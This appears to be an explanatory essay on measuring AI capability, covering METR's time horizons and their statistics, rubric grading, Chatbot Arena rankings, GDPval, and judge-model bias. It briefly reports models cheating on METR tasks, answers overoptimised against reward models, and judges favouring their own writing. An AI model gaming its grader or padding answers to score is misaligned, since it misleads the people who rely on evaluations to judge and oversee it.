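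Testers can also remove opportunities to cheat. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes records of later changes to each project. Removing internet access makes the test somewhat less realistic, since programmers normally work with it. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 items because they don't run reliably on its systems, sometimes because their tests need a network connection.

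Using several graders can reduce errors, but the effect depends on the rule for combining their decisions. Suppose each grader passes 10% of bad work and fails 10% of good work, and their mistakes are independent. If two graders must both approve, only 1% of bad work passes, but 19% of good work fails. If the majority of three graders decides, both error rates fall to 2.8%, but grading costs three times as much as with one grader.

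In practice, graders' mistakes are rarely independent. Three sets of tests based on the same pull request could all require the same unnecessary function name, and three reviewers could all miss the same well-hidden shortcut. It is better to combine graders that work differently, such as unit tests to check whether the code runs and a maintainer to judge whether it is worth merging. FrontierCode-AA separates hard requirements from the rest of the mark. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 方法论*, a patch scores zero if it fails any essential check, and between 70% and 100% otherwise.

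## Task length as a measure of progress

Even with a perfect grader, an agent benchmark saturates once models complete nearly every task. METR postpones this problem by measuring each task by how long it takes a person, then finding the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR's chart of these horizons against model release dates is now one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress. It is also easy to misread, as MIT Technology Review complained, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

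### From human times to a curve

METR times people with relevant expertise as they attempt each task. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length. Models then attempt the same tasks in a harness, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

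Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty, so going from five minutes to ten adds as much difficulty as going from five hours to ten. A program finds the values of h and β that make the model's successes and failures most likely.

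The formula is simpler in odds:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

When t equals h the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance.

For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so

4 = (289 ÷ 27)^β

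and β is ln(4) ÷ ln(10.7), or 0.585. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. For a task that takes a person 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, the odds are (289 ÷ 1,440)^0.585 = 0.39, and the chance of success is 0.39 ÷ 1.39, or 28%.

By this curve, Opus 4.5 fails one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes and completes more than one in four that take a person 24 hours, so its horizon of nearly five hours is not a strict cutoff between tasks it can and can't do. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works on them.

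### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. It is the earlier formula for small errors over many steps, with minutes of human time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, its chance of success halves with each further stretch of length h:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32h. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model, which is 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

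| Human time for the task | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

METR's curve and the curve for a constant failure rate cross at the 50% horizon but give different success rates at all other task lengths. Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. For day-long tasks, METR's curve predicts a much higher success rate than a constant failure rate does.

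Ord's model could still be right about single tasks if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. For example, if an agent never failed on half of the tasks, and its chance of success on the other half halved with every 40 minutes of task length, it would succeed on 81% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, almost exactly what METR found. The example is unrealistic, since the agent would also complete half of all tasks that take a year, but it shows how a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

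The choice of curve matters a great deal to anyone who needs high reliability. At 99% success, METR's curve gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of seven seconds, and Ord's gives it four minutes. Neither estimate is very trustworthy, because both extrapolate well beyond the 50% and 80% points that define this example.

### Why length outlasts a percentage

Lee lists METR's 50% horizons for a series of models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings. A percentage score on one set of tasks could not show this increase, because a set that GPT-3.5 could half complete would have been useless for comparing models released after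 GPT-4.

The scale has no upper limit. When models can complete the longest tasks, METR can add longer ones, and the old results stay valid because the human time assigned to each old task doesn't change. The human times put old and new tasks on the same scale, so METR doesn't need models that have been tested on both, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

METR found in 2025 that how long a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, and suggested that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

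Growth on this scale has a natural unit:

doubling time = months between two models ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every 6.3 months. By these figures, progress then sped up, with the horizon growing 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6 and doubling about every 3.4 months.

### How the tasks ran out

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. That same month, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

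Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, treats the 12-hour estimate as rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human completion times for many of the long ones were guesses. Only 19 tasks had an estimated length above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time and four reliably.

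A rough calculation shows why so few tasks give such a wide interval. If a model attempts 19 tasks of about the same length and succeeds on half, the standard error of its success rate is 11.5 points. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% doubles the estimated horizon, so one standard error changes the estimate by a factor of 2.2. The 95% interval covers a factor of about five in each direction, or roughly 2 to 63 hours for a 12-hour horizon. The lower end of METR's interval is higher because the shorter tasks also count, and Opus 4.6 did well on those.

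Error in the time-horizon estimates also makes the trend uncertain. If we take GPT-5's three hours as exact, the horizon doubled twice in the six months to Opus 4.6, or once every three months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours, the doubling time was about eight months, and if it was 66 hours, about six weeks. So the jump in February 2026 couldn't show whether progress had sped up again, though it was good evidence that Opus 4.6 was a very capable model.

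METR had already revised the measure once, in January, when it released Time Horizon 1.1 with more tasks and new evaluation software (METR, 2026). It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available and some that had never been near the frontier. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. But the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied annual growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

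The larger suite also soon reached its limit. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. By June, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to be paid to do them. If METR wanted three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task and paid $100 an hour, timing that task would cost $12,000, not counting pay for anyone who gave up. Twenty such tasks would cost $240,000, and twenty is probably too few, based on the earlier calculation.

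A handful of tasks is also easy to prepare for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. METR publishes descriptions of its tasks, so a developer who wanted a longer horizon could train a model on similar contests. Training on similar material also raised scores on MMLU and GSM8K. There is no evidence that any developer did this to raise its model's horizon, but with only six tasks, a model that improved only at cybersecurity would appear to have improved at long tasks in general.

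### Is ten times longer always as much harder?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the added difficulty per doubling vary. Difficulty for models rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

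If Fithian is right, the recent acceleration is larger than it looks on METR's chart. Between GPT-4 and o1, models crossed most of the flat stretch, with a doubling time of 6.3 months. Since o1, they have been in the range where each doubling is a real increase in difficulty, yet the doubling time has fallen to 4.8 months, even using the lower limit of 5 hours for Opus 4.6.

The flat stretch is more of a problem for 80% horizons. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. If a model succeeds about equally often on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a slight change in its success rate can move the 80% horizon most of the way between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show where the relationship between task length and success rate bends, especially as new suites add longer tasks.

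The human times are also uncertain, but METR's curve treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on LessWrong, found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

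Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks seem shorter than they are. Suppose three people finish a task in 4, 5 and 6 hours, and two others give up after 10. METR's method gives the task a length of 5 hours, though a typical person needs longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same number doesn't change the ratio between models' horizons. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, o1's horizon goes from 40 minutes to 92 and Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to nearly 28, but Opus 4.6's is still 18 times as long as o1's.

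An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, though outsiders can't test this without more of METR's data. If it did, METR's times for long tasks are too short, and it has underestimated the pace of progress. For example, if its times are right for 40-minute tasks but half what they should be for 12-hour ones, the horizon grew 36-fold from o1 to Opus 4.6, and the doubling time falls from 3.4 months to 2.7.

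### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new suite and new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The report includes robustness checks and diagnostics for the horizons, and introduces a capability index, the MCI, with its own statistical model.

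According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

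These figures reached the public through two layers of news reporting, but they fit the earlier record well. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 13-fold in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, doubling every 3.5 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is close to METR's estimate with its original suite and longer than the 89 days estimated in January. The new figure therefore supports rapid growth, about tenfold a year, but not a further acceleration during 2026.

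It also beat most expectations. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In an informal poll, ten METR staff members gave an average chance of 29% that it would pass 32 hours by then.

The weak point of the new suite is that a growing share of its task lengths may be estimated rather than timed. A 40-hour horizon can only be measured on tasks of around 40 hours and more, and estimating how long such tasks take requires much less effort than timing people doing them. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are twice what they should be, Astra's horizon is 20 hours and the doubling time since GPT-5 is 4.7 months. If they are half what they should be, the horizon is 80 hours and the doubling time is 2.7 months. ErnestScribbler's reassuring result about doubling times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because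 it depends on errors being similar for short and long tasks.

### Contrived tasks and a few human testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects, among other things, that the tasks are contrived, and he takes much of his evidence from METR's own paper. The paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real work, including that a program scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. In addition, no task involves other agents, few require the model to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few punish a single mistake.

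METR conceded the main point when it published the measure in 2025, saying that models couldn't reliably handle even fairly simple computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their rapid improvement translated into real-world impact. METR responds to the criticism more directly with its maintainer review of AI-written patches and the more open-ended tasks in its November suite.

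The maintainers' verdicts show how much automatic scoring could affect a model's 50% horizon. If a stricter grader rejected one in three of the attempts that METR's program passes, a model would have to pass METR's program 75% of the time to succeed half the time. On Opus 4.5's curve, this would reduce the 50% horizon from 289 minutes to 44. If the grader rejected half of all passes, roughly the share the maintainers rejected, a model would have to pass METR's program every time to reach 50%, and the horizon would shrink to almost nothing. The trend is less sensitive to scoring, since rejecting the same share of passes for every model would shorten all the horizons, though not by the same factor.

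Witkin also objects that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" to measure how long tasks take humans. He says METR was less open about this than about the unrealistic tasks. A small sample makes the horizons noisy, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives a fair idea of how far a biased one could shift them, though it is hard to say in which direction. Unusually able testers would make tasks look too short and so understate what models can do, while testers new to the code they worked on would make tasks look too long.

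Both objections are strong reasons not to draw conclusions about jobs from a horizon. A 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over a colleague's week, which is full of meetings, changing goals and other people's mistakes. But "almost nothing" goes too far, because the chart is good evidence that models have become much better, very quickly, at software tasks with a checkable result. A steady bias in the human times doesn't change the doubling time, and none of these errors is large enough to explain an increase from 4 minutes to a working week.

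### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

A more direct test of the chart is to look at what agents manage in ordinary use. Ramez Naam does this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are about nine hours and six hours respectively, or 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

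Naam derived the nine- and six-hour figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR did not measure them. The rule fits the models METR tested, but the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Longer estimates are extrapolations, and an error of five points would double or halve the result.

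The two scales also assume different levels of expertise. METR's task lengths are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. An expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast, which Naam says METR itself recognised. OpenAI estimates how much human work a task inside the company would need, and its researchers know their own systems well. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about 3-fold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to about 4-fold at Google. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would close the remaining gap in six or seven months. The difference in expertise could therefore explain most of the original gap, though Naam is right that it doesn't explain all of it.

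His claim about growth depends on the choice of 80%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These four numbers are enough to draw a METR-style curve for each month. The table below places the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

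| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Progress inside OpenAI looks very slow at an 80% success rate, as Naam says, but at 50% the length of task doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's 3.6 months. The October curve also has nearly the same slope as METR's curve for Opus 4.5, with the odds of success falling by a little over a third each time task length doubles. The 80% row is the least certain, because it extends the curve to tasks of a quarter of an hour from data on tasks of two hours or more. It matches Naam's 16 minutes for October, but he got that figure by adjusting OpenAI's reported results upwards.

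Naam made the adjustment because real requests can be ambiguous or impossible, and because the tools that agents use can break. Such failures disproportionately shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible for any agent, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80%. On Opus 4.5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 2.5 minutes. Improving the model would do little for the impossible requests, so the 80% horizon could stay short even as the model became much more capable. Naam says that his main conclusions survive different assumptions about these failures, but the size of the correction is uncertain, and an 80% horizon is especially sensitive to it.

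Google's data can't help with the trend. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but for a single period.

Length also only partly determines how hard a task is for agents at OpenAI. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If staff hand over more of the work that agents do well, the average success rate rises even if the agents don't improve. With the monitoring and serving-code rates above, the average is 52% when the two kinds of task are equally common and 63% when monitoring makes up 70%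 of the work. METR's trend is cleaner than OpenAI's because METR can give every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's figures are the better guide to which jobs a researcher can hand over today.

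## Grading work that has no answer key

METR's time horizons depend on tasks that a program can grade. Understanding AI describes such tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, but a lot of human work isn't. A market report or a floor plan can be good in some ways and bad in others, and two competent people may disagree about whether it is good enough. Testers have to turn those opinions into a score.

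### Marking by rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points. The grader gets the task, the answer and the rubric, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and adds up the points.

Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this method in *HealthBench*, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The score for one conversation is

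score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

In one conversation, the user's 70-year-old neighbour is lying on the floor, unresponsive but still breathing. This simplified rubric, with invented points, shows how the marking works.

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says near the start to call emergency services | 10 | yes |
| Explains how to put the neighbour in the recovery position | 8 | yes |
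| Says to keep checking the breathing and start CPR if it stops | 7 | no |
| Warns against moving the neighbour if there may be a spinal injury | 5 | no |
| Discusses possible causes at length before giving instructions | −6 | yes |

The answer earns 10 + 8 − 6 = 12 points out of a possible 30, or 40%. GPT-4.1 did the grading. Arora and colleagues found that its decisions matched those of physicians about as well as a typical physician's did.

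A rubric makes marking more consistent and shows where an answer lost points, but it covers only what its writers thought of. An answer that scored 40% would still score 40% if it also recommended a dangerous drug and no criterion mentioned drugs.

Adding up points can also hide whether the work achieved anything. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics together contain 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in a tree for each paper, and the score at each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. For each experiment, writing the code, running it and matching the published result count equally. An agent that writes all the code, runs only the minor experiment and gets the wrong result scores one third on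 the main experiment and two thirds on the minor one. Its total is (3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3) ÷ 4, or 42%, although it hasn't reproduced any result.

### Training towards the rubric

Developers can also use rubrics in training by rewarding a model for each criterion it meets. This can improve the model, but rubrics for the same subject overlap a lot, so the model may learn to put everything that usually earns points into every answer.

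Suppose there are 20 points an answer could make, and the rubric rewards five of them. An answer that makes the eight most useful points might meet three of the five criteria and score 60%. An answer that makes all 20 points scores 100% but takes two and a half times as long to read. A penalty for length would help, though the model might then drop useful points that the rubric doesn't mention.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the general problem using reward models, which are programs trained to predict how much people will like an answer. A large reward model stood in for true human preferences, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As the researchers optimised answers for a small model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores peaked and then fell.

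In the simplest version, a model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true score then follows

true score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Here d measures how strongly the program selects among the answers, α is the initial benefit, and β sets how quickly the selection starts to do harm. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the program chooses from about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, the true score falls to 0.75, although the small reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising.

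The exact curve may not apply to rubrics, which aren't reward models, but the same danger does, because a rubric is also an imperfect measure of what people want. A developer who trains a model on one rubric should therefore test it with different criteria, preferably by having people read the answers.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Picking the better of two answers is often easier than giving either one a mark. Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, collects such choices from the public. A user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names.

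To turn the votes into a ranking, the operators use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

This is the logistic curve from item response theory, with the rival's rating in place of an item's difficulty. A model rated 100 points above its rival should win 64% of the votes.

If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 70%, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, which puts A 70 points above B and B 147 points above C. Multiplying the odds gives 3.5, so A should beat C 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The prediction fails if preferences go in a circle, for example if voters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity.

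The ratings have no ceiling, because a better model can always beat the current leader. But small leads take many votes to detect. A model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of the time, and by the earlier formula for sample size, an 80% chance of detecting that lead requires about 9,500 votes between the two models.

A ranking based on votes can also lose its value without reaching a maximum. If two models both answer a question correctly, voters can only choose based on things like length, layout and friendliness. As models improve, this happens with more everyday questions, so the votes become a weaker measure of ability.

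In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had experts judge some of the pairs of answers that the public had voted on. The experts agreed with the public's votes 72% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90%. So the votes aren't arbitrary, but they depend on which questions people ask and what they notice in the answers.

In 2024 Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a correction for style. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry calculation to estimate how two models would compare if their answers looked alike. This makes padding less effective at raising a model's score, but it also lowers the score of a model whose longer answers really are more helpful.

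### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accuse the Arena of favouring large companies. They found that a few developers could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

The Arena, under its later name LMArena, replied that its policy on unreleased models was public and that any developer could submit more models. It also argued that a lucky result can't last, since a released model's rating comes to depend on new votes.

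A rough calculation supports the last point. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of at least 6 points. If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, the top-rated one would have scored about 13 points too high by chance, and new votes would gradually remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated from simulations that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points. Luck can't produce a gain that large with so many votes, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters like them.

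But new votes can't correct for a model that a developer has tuned to please voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, built for conversation, on the Arena leaderboard, and it ranked second. The downloadable version was added later and ranked 32nd. The Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a judge model and fixed questions, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it doesn't answer the complaint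 that some companies had much more data to train on.

### Paid work, judged by professionals

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals to judge whole pieces of work, whereas most Arena voters spend a few seconds on a chat reply. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and produced the human versions, which took about seven hours each on average.

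A grader from the same occupation sees the request and two pieces of work, without being told which one is from a model. The grader then says which is better, or that they are equally good. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% wins or ties, and GPT-5 had 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D product designs, architectural plans, animated videos and video games. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was almost 29. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of the projects, and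 GPT-5 passed on 1.7%.

Within about a month in autumn 2025, the same model matched or beat professionals 39% of the time on one test and 2% on the other. Several differences between the tests contribute to this gap.

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists mainly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce fairly easily. Many of the freelance projects require a model to look at a picture, a video or a 3D object, notice what is wrong and fix it. Agents often delivered damaged files or left out parts of the work.

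Errors also add up over a large project, as they do over many steps. A hypothetical agent that gets each part of a job right 70% of the time would complete 49% of two-part jobs but only 2.8% of ten-part jobs. One agent could therefore produce both headline results with the same skill at each part.

The tests also use different grading standards. A GDPval grader can prefer a well-presented report with a small omission, while a client paying for a finished product may reject it for that omission. Each result fairly describes its own set of tasks, but neither estimates the share of jobs that AI can do. Both comparisons are a year old, so the low score on freelance projects shouldn't be taken as a limit on what models can do in late 2026.

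### When a model does the marking

Hiring professionals to grade a model's work is expensive. If 220 comparisons take an hour each and graders earn $100 an hour, grading one model costs $22,000. A judge model can do the grading in minutes, and GDPval, HealthBench and PaperBench all have one.

In GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The judge in PaperBench, which uses much narrower criteria, did better, with an F1 score of 0.83 against an expert's decisions. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. Judge models seem to work best when people have already divided the problem into small questions.

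Answer length is a well-known source of bias. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be brief and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After they corrected for length, much as the Arena does, the range narrowed to 41.9%–51.6%.

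Judge models may also favour their own work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and that an early Claude model gave itself one about 25 points higher, but there was too little data to be sure that this was bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides better evidence. It found that when models were trained to recognise their own writing, those that became better at recognising it also preferred it more strongly.

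These studies used older models, and newer judges may be less biased. Testers can check for bias by having judge models from two different companies grade the same work. If each judge ranks its own company's model first, neither ranking is safe to use.

### Judging work better than the judge's own

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, as with the Hadamard matrix, but judging an essay or a business plan may be as hard as writing one. A judge that wouldn't have noticed a flaw in its own work will probably miss the same flaw in someone else's.

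A judge can make mistakes even when grading answers to problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It was wrong in 14 of the 20 cases, often because it followed the mistakes in the answers it was reading. When it first solved each problem separately and then compared the answers with its own solution, it was wrong in only 3. The judge in the transcript study described earlier showed a similar weakness when it preferred a derivation that contained an error.

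On harder questions, the judge's own solution may be wrong. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves. A human-written reference answer helped so much that a small judge with a good reference could beat a much stronger one that relied on a model's answer. But open-ended work has no reference answer that covers every good solution.

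Testers can correct a judge by having experts mark a small sample:

corrected score = judge's pass rate on all the work + (experts' pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 200, it passes 78% and the experts pass 66%. The corrected score is 80 + (66 − 78), or 68%.

The correction removes the judge's average error, but it needs a lot of expert marking when the judge is weak. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is marking, no such method can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half. A test that would need 2,000 expert marks without a judge still needs at least 1,000 with such a judge. This limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them.

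### METR's judgement tasks

Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report describes two judgement tasks from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, both relevant to automating AI research.

In the first, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them. METR employees considered none of the designs useful. According to the same account, however, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

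These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. For example, a design might be clear and workable, but METR might still learn nothing it wants to know from it. If that is the explanation, counting useful designs would show no progress in a year, while the broader rating shows a real improvement. Similarly, counting only finished tasks can miss progress that partial credit would show.

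Evaluators who find no useful designs also have to report how many they rated. If METR's staff had rated 20 designs by one model and found none useful, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the model's true success rate would still be 16%. With 200 designs, it would be about 2%.

METR's staff are well placed to recognise a useful evaluation because designing them is their job. But they work for one organisation and may share its ideas about what makes an evaluation good. Ratings from another group, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would help show how much the result depends on METR's taste.

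In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This directly tests models as judges, and the result is a reason not to let them grade arguments unsupervised. The size of the gap is harder to determine because philosophical arguments have no answer key. A test like this has to use human opinions as its standard in some form, and philosophers often disagree.

Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no natural unit, so progress can't be expressed as a doubling time, as it can for time horizons.

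### A ceiling made by disagreement

When experts disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, even a perfect model can't get a perfect score. Suppose one piece really is better, and each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Graders in GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they err independently and at the same rate, each picks the better work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better than the professional's would therefore win only about 82% of the comparisons.

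The table shows what happens to other models, and how much it helps to take a majority vote of three graders.

| True win rate | Measured with one grader | Measured with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% | 71% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |
| 100% | 82% | 92% |

The step from 90% to 100%, which ends the model's failures, adds less than seven points with one grader.

This calculation goes too far in putting GPT-5.4's 83.0% at GDPval's ceiling, because ties count in the model's favour and experts probably disagree most when two pieces of work are close in quality. If a model's work became clearly better, the graders would agree more often and the ceiling would rise. Still, a score in the eighties on a test like this may leave much less room for improvement than it appears to.

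By the same formula, the automatic grader trails the experts by more in accuracy than in agreement. It agrees with experts 66% of the time, and they agree with one another 71% of the time. If an expert is right 82% of the time, the grader is right only about 75% of the time, so it makes about 25 errors in 100 comparisons, against 18 for the expert.

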